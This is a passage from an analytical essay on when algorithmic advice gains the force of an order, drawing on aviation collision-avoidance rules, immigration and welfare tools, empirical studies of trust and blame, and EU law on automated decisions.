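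The BFU concluded that the system's design allows only one response to a resolution advisory, which is to follow it. But Flight International noted that the Tupolev's flight manual, the Russian regulations and even the guidance from the system's manufacturer ranked a controller's instructions above the advisory. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the investigators still criticized the Tupolev's pilots, but criticized the Swiss air traffic service most.

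There had been a warning seventeen months earlier, on January 31, 2001, when a trainee controller in Japan mixed up two Japan Airlines flights and told a climbing Boeing 747, instead of a DC-10, to descend. The aircraft's collision-avoidance systems then issued advisories for the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain kept descending because he could see the other aircraft, had already started down with the engines at idle, and feared that pulling up would cause a stall. The airline's manual permitted this, since it required pilots to follow an advisory unless they considered it unsafe.

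The DC-10's first officer later said he had wondered why the other aircraft kept rushing toward them when his own crew was following the system's instructions. The two aircraft, with 677 people aboard, passed about 135 meters apart. The violent maneuver seriously injured nine people on the 747. Japanese investigators calculated that the gap would have been nearly 500 meters if the 747's captain had followed the advisory.

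In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, changed its procedures. Although the message is still called a resolution advisory, crews must now follow it immediately, "unless doing so would jeopardize the safety of the airplane". They must follow it even if a controller says otherwise, and even if they think they can see that the other aircraft is no threat, because they may be looking at the wrong one. They must never maneuver in the opposite direction to the advisory.

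### Why binding force makes sense in the air

The new rule closely fits Raz's description of a directive. Pilots must disregard two things they would normally consider, the controller's instruction and their own view of the traffic, but they may still consider whether the maneuver would wreck the aircraft.

Critics of Raz ask how anyone can know when to break such a rule without doing the thinking that the rule was meant to replace. Raz answers that people should depart from it only in clear cases. Under ICAO's rules, stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings take priority over the advisory, and each has its own alarm, so these clear cases are easy to recognize. The more general exception for safety still requires judgment. The 747's captain could have invoked it, although the ban on maneuvering in the opposite direction would have counted against him.

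One argument for the rule is that a crew with five seconds to respond has no time to ask the controller what he knows or compare his information with the system's. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) points out that the controller may not know that an advisory exists, so his instruction may contradict it by accident, as happened at Überlingen.

Coordination is a stronger argument, because it applies even to a pilot with excellent judgment. Suppose that each pilot obeys the advisory 90% of the time and otherwise goes the opposite way, independently of the other pilot. Both obey in 81% of encounters, and the aircraft separate. Both disobey in 1%, and the aircraft still separate because they have swapped directions. In the remaining 18%, one pilot obeys and the other doesn't, so both aircraft climb or both descend.

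The Japanese case ended with such a swap. At the last moment the DC-10's pilots abandoned their advisory and pulled up, while the 747 kept descending against its own. The pilots avoided a collision by sight, but one pilot's independent judgment had helped create the danger.

The need for both crews to follow the same rule doesn't by itself show that the rule should put the machine first. At Überlingen, a rule that put the controller first might have worked too, if both crews had followed it. The collision happened at 34,890 feet. If the Boeing had stayed level at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev had descended as it did, they would have passed about 1,100 feet apart. They collided because the crews followed different rules. The system is a better choice than the controller mainly because it instructs both crews within seconds and doesn't need a free telephone line.

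A critic in FlightGlobal argued that authorities should make a maneuver mandatory only if they know it works, and that the system's algorithm fails in some conflicts between three or more aircraft. The Tupolev's crew apparently believed they were in such a conflict. This is a serious objection to a rule without exceptions, but it has to be weighed against the risk of letting each crew decide whether the algorithm has failed, since the other crew can't know what they will decide.

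The rule also works only when people follow it. In June 2011, two airliners near Bern came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. One crew had started following the advisory, then switched to the controller's instructions, according to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) reposted on a pilots' forum.

Bail, welfare and medical decisions rarely have these features. A judge may have only minutes to decide, but that is long enough to hear a reason for doing something else. The safety of the ruling also doesn't depend on a second judge making the opposite one. An agency might want similar cases to get similar treatment, which is a kind of coordination, but one inconsistent ruling doesn't make the others disastrous. If a tool in one of these fields has the force of an order, that force needs a different justification.

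### Override rules and targets

Few agencies announce that staff must obey a tool. More often, they make it hard for staff to disagree with it. At US immigration authorities, for example, supervisors overruled officers who ordered release against the software's advice.

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool suggests action on people's immigration cases. In November 2024, the *Guardian* described documents about it that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained under freedom of information law. Officials had to give a written explanation for rejecting a suggestion but not for accepting one. The Home Office said that a person reviewed every suggestion.

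A suggestion can carry a good deal of force even when an official is free to reject it. Suppose an official reviews 40 cases in a day, has doubts about ten of the suggestions, and needs six minutes to explain each rejection. Rejecting all ten would add an hour of work, so the official will probably reject the suggestions that are plainly wrong and let the doubtful ones through.

Asking people to justify an override has some merit, since having to write down a reason might prevent some bad overrides. But when only overrides require a reason, the agency's records show managers why staff rejected suggestions and not why they accepted bad ones. Asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances would fix this with little extra work, and would make agreeing take slightly more effort.

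Poland's employment offices began sorting unemployed people into three profiles in 2014. Software calculated the profile from an interview and the office's records, and the profile determined what help a person could get. Clerks could change the profile but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Clerks reportedly had little time, worried about how their supervisors would react and thought the computer was objective.

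The low rate doesn't prove clerks were deferring, since they may have agreed with most of the profiles. It also doesn't count clerks who got a different profile by recording an answer differently. But it would be surprising if a short questionnaire had matched the clerks' own judgment 99 times out of 100. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the rules on profiling needed a firmer basis in statute, and the government ended the system in 2019. Austria's employment service developed a comparable tool.

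A staff target, like an override rule, can give an algorithm's output the force of an order, even when the output names no action. nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation center after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, which calls the tool a guide and says it doesn't use the tool to decide what to cover. In November 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%.

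For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. A target that tight turned the forecast into an instruction. If it applied to each patient, it left no room for even one extra day. If it applied to an employee's average, an extra day for one patient had to be offset by a shorter stay for another.

The target also makes the forecast harder to check. Normally, if patients stay longer than a model predicted, its developers can see that it was wrong. Once staff have to make stays match the predictions, the predictions will look accurate even if patients are going home too early. The forecast then works like the shopper's list in Anscombe's example, which guides what is bought, and no longer like the detective's, which records it.

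Hobbes would also have worried about a conflict of interest. His first condition for a good counsellor is that the counsellor's interests don't conflict with those of the person being advised, and an insurer saves money on every day of care it doesn't pay for.

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that it had used the tool in place of doctors' judgment. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed the breach-of-contract claims to continue. The plaintiffs argue that their insurance documents promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

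### What a name or a description adds

Rules and targets give advice force by changing what happens to people who reject it. A name might have a similar effect with less effort, if people assume that anything called "artificial intelligence" is more likely to be right than they are.

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) tested ten names that researchers have used for the same kind of system. In the first study, 397 people each rated one name, with no description of what the system did. They rated "artificial intelligence", "computer" and "computer program" high in competence, and "decision support system" and "sophisticated statistical model" much lower. The choice of name accounted for 18% of the variation in perceived competence and 44% of the variation in familiarity.

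"Decision support system" is the only one of the ten names that describes the output's intended role. People may take "support" as a sign that the machine isn't good enough to decide, but the name differs from the others in too many ways to be sure.

The same participants judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The system's name made no significant difference to these judgments. Langer and colleagues suggest that asking people to compare a system with a human may lead them to think of it simply as "not a human", whatever its name.

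In their second study, 622 people read a short story in which either a manager or a system made a decision about an employee called Chris. The system had one of six names. People rated "algorithm" and "sophisticated statistical model" as fairer than "artificial intelligence", and trusted them more, but the ranking depended on the task. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of the six when the system evaluated Chris's performance and the worst when it assigned him maintenance work.

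The name given to a system could change a study's conclusion. For assigning work, people trusted an "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence" significantly less than a manager, but the gap was not significant for a "computer program" or a "robot". For evaluating performance, they trusted the manager more than the system under every name.

These results are about reputation, since nobody in either study received advice or had to decide whether to follow it. The stories in the second study also said that the system decided without human intervention. Participants associated "artificial intelligence" with high competence in one study but trusted it relatively little in the other, so it would be risky to guess from these results how a caseworker would respond to a suggestion with that label.

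Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, measured how far people followed advice. Online workers answered questions such as what percentage of a mixed color was purple, giving a number from 0 to 100. They then saw a suggestion and gave a final answer. The suggestion was always the worker's own first answer plus or minus a random number between 6 and 9, so a suggestion from an "expert" was no better than any other. A worker who first answered 40, saw a suggestion of 48 and then answered 44 had moved halfway to the suggestion, which counted as 50% influence.

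In the first experiment, the adviser was described as either an AI system with an impressive name or another online worker, and each had supposedly scored higher than most participants in an earlier experiment. The AI's average influence was 57%, compared with 45% for the worker. The second experiment described the human advisers as a group of experienced experts and the AI as an algorithm that combined several online workers' answers. This reversed the result, with the experts having 58% influence and the algorithm 45%.

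A third experiment compared six descriptions:

| Description of the adviser | Average influence |
|---|---|
| A group of experts | 69% |
| An AI system that scored higher than most participants | 61% |
| A computer picked at random from an earlier experiment | 56% |
| An algorithm that combined several workers' answers | 51% |
| A person picked at random from an earlier experiment | 44% |
| An online worker who scored higher than most participants | 41% |

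After correction for multiple comparisons, only the experts' lead over the two ordinary humans was statistically significant. The descriptions made more difference for humans than for machines, perhaps because people already assume computers are fairly good at estimating numbers.

Hou and Jung also asked participants about the adviser's "expert power" (its knowledge and competence) and "legitimate power" (the influence that comes with a position). In the first two experiments, differences in expert power, but not in legitimate power, statistically accounted for the whole effect of the adviser's identity.

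Participants also rated the adviser with the better description higher on legitimate power. In the first experiment, the AI scored 12.1 and the online worker 10.4 on a scale from 3 to 21, although neither had any authority over the participants. People who think an adviser is competent may start to feel that it is entitled to direct them. But participants gave these ratings after receiving the advice, so those who had followed an adviser may have rated it higher to justify their choice.

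The samples were also small and heavily screened. Hou and Jung kept 47 of the 120 people in the first experiment, 36 of 120 in the second and 129 of 408 in the third. They had registered the screening criteria in advance, but one criterion removed anyone whose influence score was far outside the expected range, so the screening depended partly on the outcome they were measuring. Participants who ignored the "Galaxy II Artificial Intelligence System" also didn't have to write an explanation or face a supervisor.

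## Who owns the decision and who is blamed for it

Even where staff have little freedom to disagree with a tool, the organization usually records the decision as the staff's. If the result is bad, somebody may ask whose decision it really was (decision ownership), who can justify it (answerability) and who is to blame (accountability). Zeiser treats these as separate questions. Most philosophical writing on responsibility for AI is about blame, because it grew out of debates about self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Zeiser argues that software that only gives advice also creates a problem of ownership, and that finding someone to blame doesn't solve it.

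### Susan's shortlist

Zeiser's main example is Susan, a recruiter who can offer a job to only one of many applicants. If she read every application herself, her choice would reflect what she values. She wants a diverse workforce but sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first, and she likes a strong work ethic but is wary of workaholics. She doesn't have time to read everything, so software ranks the applicants and recommends the most promising ones. She understands roughly how it works, but not how it weighs experience against education or how it treats a stated commitment to diversity.

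The argument has four steps:

1. A decision belongs to a person to the extent that it expresses that person's value judgments.
2. A recommendation depends on value judgments about what the decision is for, which means are acceptable, and how much the costs and side effects matter.
3. Susan hasn't endorsed the value judgments in her software, because she doesn't know what they are.
4. Those judgments have a significant influence on whom she hires.

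Zeiser concludes that the decision would have been more Susan's own if she had understood and endorsed those judgments. This can be true even if the software made no mistake. Suppose it scores two finalists out of 10, giving Ana 9 for experience and 5 for teamwork, and Ben 6 for experience and 8 for teamwork. If experience counts for 60% of the total, Ana wins by 7.4 to 6.8. If teamwork counts for 60%, Ben wins by 7.2 to 6.6. Susan could agree with all four scores and still hire the person she would have turned down if she had chosen the weights.

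Zeiser says that if the software just happens to use the weights Susan would have chosen, that isn't enough to make the decision hers, because she needs to have known what the software valued. But he also draws on the philosopher Robin Zheng's idea that biased behavior clearly belongs to people who *would* endorse their bias if they were aware of it. By that test, a lucky match would make the decision Susan's, since she would endorse the weights if she saw them. Zeiser's stricter condition makes more sense for answerability, because a recruiter who doesn't know the weights can't explain to Ben why he lost, even if she would have agreed with them.

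Susan also owns her choice to rely on the software. If she made it to save time, the hire reflects how much she values her time, but not what she values in a colleague.

It isn't always good for a decision to express the values of the person who makes it. If Kentucky's recommendation made judges' rulings reflect the legislature's view of detention more than their own, the law was working as intended. Zeiser leaves open which decisions need this kind of ownership. The case for it is stronger in hiring for a small team than in bail, where a defendant could reasonably object that his freedom depends on which judge handles his case.

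### Do assessments leave the values to the user?

If the problem is that recommendations contain value judgments, one solution is to provide only assessments, so that a judge still has to weigh the harm of detention against the risk of misconduct.

Somebody chose what the algorithm predicts. Suppose one defendant has an 18% chance of missing court and a 2% chance of rearrest, another has the reverse, and neither would do both. A tool that predicts the chance of either outcome gives each defendant a score of 20%. A judge who cares much more about new crimes than missed hearings would want to treat them differently, but the score counts both outcomes equally, so it doesn't show the difference. A hiring tool has the same problem. "Good performance" might mean high sales, praise from managers or staying for two years, and each definition would favor different applicants.

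Setting the threshold for a label such as "high risk" also involves a value judgment. If a model labels a mole "potentially cancerous" whenever the probability is above 5%, it will alarm many healthy people, but a threshold of 30% would miss more cancers.

Zeiser draws on the philosopher Justin Biddle, who finds such choices throughout the development of a model, from collecting the data to picking a standard of fairness. Buolamwini and Gebru's study found that commercial software for classifying faces by gender made the most errors on women with darker skin, largely because of unrepresentative training data. Correcting the data isn't neutral either, because it requires a view about which groups the software should serve well.

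Zeiser acknowledges that people have always depended on facts that other people produced. A doctor who relies on a clinical trial, for example, also depends on the researchers' choices. Zeiser thinks machine learning may be worse because developers often make these choices by intuition and don't write them down. This is mostly a difference in documentation, and a developer could reduce it by publishing what the model predicts, where its thresholds are and why.

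Zeiser suggests that ownership comes in degrees, which seems right. A judge who gets a well-explained probability owns more of the ruling than one who gets only "release recommended", because the first judge still decides how to weigh the harms. A judge who hears "high risk" without knowing what the risk is or where "high" begins may own no more of the ruling than one who gets a recommendation along with its cut-off.

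### Endorsing, adjusting or withholding the values

One of the three remedies Zeiser considers is to show people the value judgments in a tool so that they can endorse or reject them. Current methods for explaining AI systems help only partly. Susan might learn from an explanation that Ben would have made the shortlist with two more years of experience, but not why experience should matter that much. Zeiser therefore prefers models that are simple enough to understand from the start. For a recommendation based on a cut-off, though, the most important value judgment is a single number, which a court could display next to the advice.

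Zeiser's second remedy is to let people adjust the tool, because seeing the number doesn't help someone who disagrees with it. The ethicist Rosalind McDougall has proposed this for medicine, where a tool could rank treatments according to whether a patient cares more about living longer or avoiding side effects. Zeiser thinks that people should state or select their preferences, and that software that infers them from personal data makes it harder for people to recognize the values involved.

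Letting people adjust a tool suits choices that mainly affect the person whose values it applies. It suits a court much less well, because 60 judges with 60 different cut-offs would lose the consistency that a shared recommendation can provide. A company might also forbid Susan to set the weight for diversity to zero. In both cases the institution has a legitimate interest in overriding the individual's values, so the individual has to give up some ownership of the decision.

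The last remedy is to provide only descriptions. But assessments also contain hidden values, and withholding the algorithm's answer often fails to improve decisions and sometimes makes them worse. It also doesn't guarantee that decisions will reflect values people would defend in public. For example, a judge who sees only a score may set money bail to protect his reputation.

### An overseer with one button

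Zeiser's argument is about whose values a decision expresses, but people may feel responsible for a decision even if it doesn't express their own values. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether people feel less responsible when software narrows their options.

The study's 274 participants watched videos from ten flights of a delivery drone. Each flight ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose a response. Everyone saw the same six actions, but for some people an AI had grayed out the ones it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Participants could also reject all the actions. On the first nine flights, the AI always left a correct action available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience at least one crash.

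Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone". Those who had only one available action felt less responsible than any other group. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and understood it less well. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly.

The one-action condition resembles many tools that officially make recommendations, in that the software proposes something and the person can approve or refuse it. But participants refused in fewer than 2% of decisions across the experiment, probably because refusing would not have saved the drone. Those with one button felt less responsible, even though they could refuse.

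The group with one action also made significantly better decisions than the others, and the groups with two, four and six did about equally well. Faas and colleagues are optimistic that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. In this experiment, however, only the restriction to one action measurably improved decisions, and it made people feel less responsible.

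Part of the difference in felt responsibility may come from how often people had crashed, not from how many options they had. During the first nine flights, people given one action could crash only by refusing the correct action or running out of time, while the others could also choose the wrong action. The others had therefore probably crashed more often before they answered the question.

The tenth flight also shows that feeling responsible may have little to do with having control. Nobody could have saved that drone, yet people who had several useless options felt more responsible than people who had one. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by adding "pseudo-choices", options that make an overseer feel in charge but don't affect the outcome.

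### Sharing responsibility with a machine

Having software as a partner can also make people take on more responsibility. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,801 participants in total. Participants imagined processing bank loans with a partner, or read about someone else who did. The partner was either an AI system or another employee. An internal investigation then found the pair responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but didn't identify which member had caused it.

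Participants divided the responsibility between the two partners on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the average share they assigned to the human whose partner varied.

| Whose responsibility, and for what | Partner is an AI | Partner is a human |
|---|---|---|
| Own, for discrimination (first study) | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Own, for loans too large to repay | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Own, for discrimination (fourth study) | 55.6 | 45.3 |
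| Someone else's, for discrimination | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| Someone else's, for falsified finances | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| Someone else's, for a filing error | 65.0 | 53.8 |

The human's share of the responsibility was 7 to 13 points higher with an AI partner in every comparison, and every difference was statistically significant. People assigned less responsibility to themselves than to others, but they also accepted a larger share when their partner was an AI. Participants still gave the AI between about a third and a half of the responsibility.

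Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as less free to act on its own. In the study that measured this, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points. But participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have adjusted the rating to fit their earlier answer. The researchers also didn't preregister the studies. Their scale left out the bank that bought the system and the company that built it, both of which a real loan officer could blame.

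People may assign responsibility to whoever seems free to choose, which would explain the two seemingly conflicting sets of results. In the loan stories, the human appeared freer than the AI. In the drone experiment, the AI left some people with almost no freedom, and they felt less responsible.

If this is right, calling an output "advisory" could lead outsiders to hold the user more responsible, because the word implies that the user was free to disagree. A caseworker who needs a supervisor's approval to depart from the advice would feel less free than the label suggests, and people who know only the label might blame the caseworker more than seems fair. Nobody has tested this directly. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest comparing an AI described as an adviser with one described as a joint decision-maker, and varying how far procedures constrain the human.

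### Blaming the adviser

When people divide 100 points of blame between two parties, blaming one more means blaming the other less. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha instead asked about one party at a time in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021). Their 394 American participants read about real defendants from Broward County, Florida, whom the risk assessment tool COMPAS had scored from 1 to 10. The researchers needed advice rather than scores, so they labeled 1 to 5 "grant bail" and 6 to 10 "deny bail". This rule turned an assessment into a recommendation, and most participants would have had no reason to notice it.

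In one study, a judge always followed advice from either an AI program or another judge. In the other, either the AI or a judge decided alone. Each participant read eight cases and rated statements about the adviser or the decision-maker from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The statements covered several meanings of responsibility, including whether the adviser had the authority to prevent further crimes, should justify its advice, or deserved blame.

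People assigned humans more responsibility than AI for the task itself. They were more likely to say that a human had the necessary skills, was in charge and had a duty to see the job done. This was true even for advisers, although the judge followed the AI's advice as closely as the human's. Whether humans and AI advised or decided, people did not differ significantly in how much they blamed them, saw them as causing the outcome or thought they owed compensation. Human decision-makers got about half a point more praise than AI ones, but human advisers did not get more praise than AI advisers.

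Participants agreed most with the statement that the adviser or decision-maker should justify itself. They expected this slightly less of an AI adviser than of a human one, by 0.17 points, but their expectations of AI and human decision-makers did not differ significantly. Calling the AI's output advice therefore did little to lower the expectation that the AI justify itself. Participants also assigned more blame when the advice or decision was to grant bail than when it was to deny bail, which supports the idea that judges have more to fear from leniency.

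Lima and colleagues did not ask about the judge who followed the advice. People who blame an AI adviser may blame the judge less as a result, or they may blame the judge just as much. The study therefore doesn't show that following a recommendation protects a person from blame. Ratings of blame were also low overall, which makes a difference between humans and AI harder to detect.

### Doctors who disagree with the tool

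Malpractice studies do measure how people judge the human who receives the advice. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults, 1,356 of whom passed their checks, and asked them to judge a doctor as jurors might. The doctor was treating a woman with ovarian cancer, and an AI system had recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

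*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants, German adults and German physicians. The physicians matter because German courts decide these cases without juries and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Average rating of the doctor's decision | Accepted standard dose | Rejected standard dose | Accepted larger dose | Rejected larger dose |
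|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

The comparison between accepting and rejecting the standard dose exaggerates the effect of the AI, because a doctor who rejects the standard dose also departs from normal practice. It is fairer to compare doctors who gave the same dose. Among the Americans in 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had advised against it, a difference of 1.22. For a doctor who gave the larger dose, the difference was also 1.22 (5.09 against 3.87).

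In the same table, following normal practice by giving the standard dose instead of the larger one raised the rating by 0.68, whether the doctor agreed or disagreed with the AI. For these participants, following the AI protected a doctor almost twice as much as following normal practice.

In 2023, the same calculation for Americans gives 0.42 for following the AI and 0.29 for following normal practice. Tacconelli and colleagues describe this as a successful replication. The pattern is the same, but following the AI gave doctors only about a third as much protection as in the earlier study. The participants came from a different survey panel and answered a slightly different question, so a change in public opinion may explain only part of the drop. The German results are less consistent. German adults penalized disagreement with the AI only slightly, and the 248 physicians, who were generally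 more lenient, penalized it mainly when the doctor had also departed from the standard dose.

The patient was harmed in every version, so a doctor who rejected the advice had apparently rejected good advice, while one who accepted it had followed bad advice. People judged the mistake more harshly when the doctor had gone against the tool, which fits both McLaughlin and Spiess's model and Albright's account. Tobia and colleagues didn't test a version without an AI, so they can't tell whether agreeing with the tool lowered the risk of liability or disagreeing with it raised the risk.

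Research suggests that radiologists can be blamed more for an error when they disagreed with an AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people considered a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality that an AI had detected. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, said missing such an abnormality could be worse for the radiologist than missing one with no AI involved.

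The AI in that case gave an assessment, not a recommendation. Labeling output "for information only" may therefore give little protection to a professional who disagrees with an assessment that turns out to be right. However, none of these studies varied the label.

How the doctor uses the tool also matters. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a later experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, in which 282 participants considered the case of a radiologist who missed bleeding in a patient's brain that an AI had correctly flagged. The patient received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. Half of the participants were told that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and the rest were told that the radiologist had looked once before seeing it and again afterwards.

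Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who looked once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who looked twice, even though the diagnosis and the harm were the same. Participants may have credited the extra effort, or they may have seen the first reading as evidence that the radiologist had formed an independent judgment. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would also reduce liability when the AI misses something.

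Double reading takes more of the radiologist's time. The same team found earlier that telling mock jurors the AI's error rate also made them less likely to find the radiologist liable. Presenting the error rate costs a hospital much less than double reading, provided the hospital knows the rate and the court allows the evidence.

Participants made these judgments after reading short written scenarios, without hearing from lawyers or opposing experts or deliberating as a jury, so the percentages don't predict verdicts. But doctors can worry about lawsuits without ever having lost one. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, told Penn State that the consequences of disagreeing with AI and being wrong give radiologists a reason to go along with it. Patients then face unnecessary tests and anxiety.

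Doctors' expectations about blame vary. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* expected that if a doctor trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault". Others in the study worried instead about the legal risk of departing from the tool's output. That worry may fade with experience. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* reports that some radiologists in Britain's National Health Service were wary of disagreeing with software that read chest X-rays, but soon became comfortable overriding it. They knew they could see the patient's history and earlier images, while the software analysed each X-ray in isolation.

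### Telling doctors who is responsible

If doctors' beliefs about blame affect how they use advice, a hospital might improve their decisions by stating clearly who is responsible. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, an experiment published in July 2026, Liu and Wu varied this statement while keeping the AI the same.

The experiment began with 105 licensed physicians in China. Nine failed attention checks and were excluded, leaving 96, with 24 in each of four groups. Every physician diagnosed the same ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from the country's medical licensing exam. For each case, the physician gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, then gave the physician its own diagnosis and explanation, as an assessment rather than a recommendation. If the two diagnoses differed,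 the physician could revise the original one.

Before starting, three of the groups read a statement about how responsibility was divided between physicians and the AI's developers, and prompts during the cases reinforced it. The full-responsibility group read that the physician was fully responsible, and the equal-responsibility group read that physicians and developers were equally responsible. In the group Liu and Wu call dynamic, reminders about responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group got no statement.

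| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The dynamic group's accuracy was 12.5 percentage points higher than the control group's, or a little more than one extra correct diagnosis in ten cases. The difference was statistically significant, but the confidence interval ran from 4.3 to 20.7 points, so the true benefit could be small. The equal group's 9.6-point disadvantage was not significant (*p* = 0.07). Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference to average accuracy. However, with 24 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect of several points in either direction.

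The last column measures how closely physicians' confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, matched their accuracy, with lower numbers meaning a closer match. If Liu and Wu compared each group's average confidence with its average accuracy, and the physicians were overconfident, those in the equal group averaged about 0.88 in confidence but got only half of the cases right. Their calibration was significantly worse than the control group's, which is stronger evidence of harm than the fall in accuracy.

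The groups were about equally accurate before they saw the AI's diagnosis, so the differences arose from what they did with it. Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than those in the other two groups, and the equal and dynamic groups did not differ significantly from each other in how often they did so. Yet their final accuracy differed by 22 points. The dynamic group must have been better at telling when to change, which a simple measure of deference would not show.

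Liu and Wu suggest, as a possible explanation, that people who share responsibility equally may leave some of the thinking to the AI, but they didn't measure how responsible anyone felt. Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups reported less mental effort and took less of the credit for the diagnoses. If feeling less responsible makes doctors careless, it is odd that the physicians who took less credit included both the most accurate and the least accurate.

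The physicians knew which statement they had read, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected. Nobody could sue them over a written case, so the statement carried no real threat. Liu and Wu preregistered their plan before collecting data but entered the study in a clinical trial registry only afterwards. They warn that reminders might lose their effect as doctors get used to them.

The success of the dynamic group may have nothing to do with responsibility. A reminder that appears when two diagnoses conflict also prompts the physician to reconsider. A larger experiment could include a group that sees "the diagnoses differ, please check the case again" at the same moment, with no mention of who is responsible. If that group did equally well, hospitals could use the reminder without first settling how doctors and developers should share the blame.

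## When a score counts as a decision in European law

A hospital can tell its doctors how it divides responsibility between them and a tool's developers, but the law may divide it differently. In the EU, legal responsibility depends a lot on which act counts as the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about people that software makes on its own. For years, a company could argue that its software only produced a score and that the decision came later, when somebody used the score. In December 2023, the EU's highest court held that producing the score can itself be the decision.

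### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

An organization may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organization relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must include safeguards of its own. Stricter limits apply to using sensitive data, such as health records. People are also entitled to "meaningful information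 about the logic involved".

Suppose a bank's software turns down a loan application without anyone reviewing it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation protects the applicant, who also has a right to learn how the software works. If the software only labels the application "high risk", and an employee reads the whole file before turning it down, the applicant probably can't use Article 22. The right to learn how the software works also becomes uncertain, because national courts disagree about whether it extends beyond decisions covered by that article. The regulation doesn't define "decision", and these differences give an organization a good reason to call its software an aid.

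Lawyers also used to disagree about whether Article 22 was a prohibition or a right that each person had to assert. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) describes the first reading as the majority view. The minority reading would have left little protection for people who didn't know that software had decided their case. The EU's highest court has sided with the majority, so an organization must qualify for an exception before it automates a decision, even if nobody complains.

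### The credit agency's defense

The court settled that point in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a private German credit agency that scores how likely people are to do things such as repay a loan, by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. It sells these scores to lenders and other businesses but grants no loans itself.

A lender turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in broad terms, according to the legal scholar Nathan Genicot in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, saying they were trade secrets. It also said that it only sent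 information to its customers, who made the decisions.

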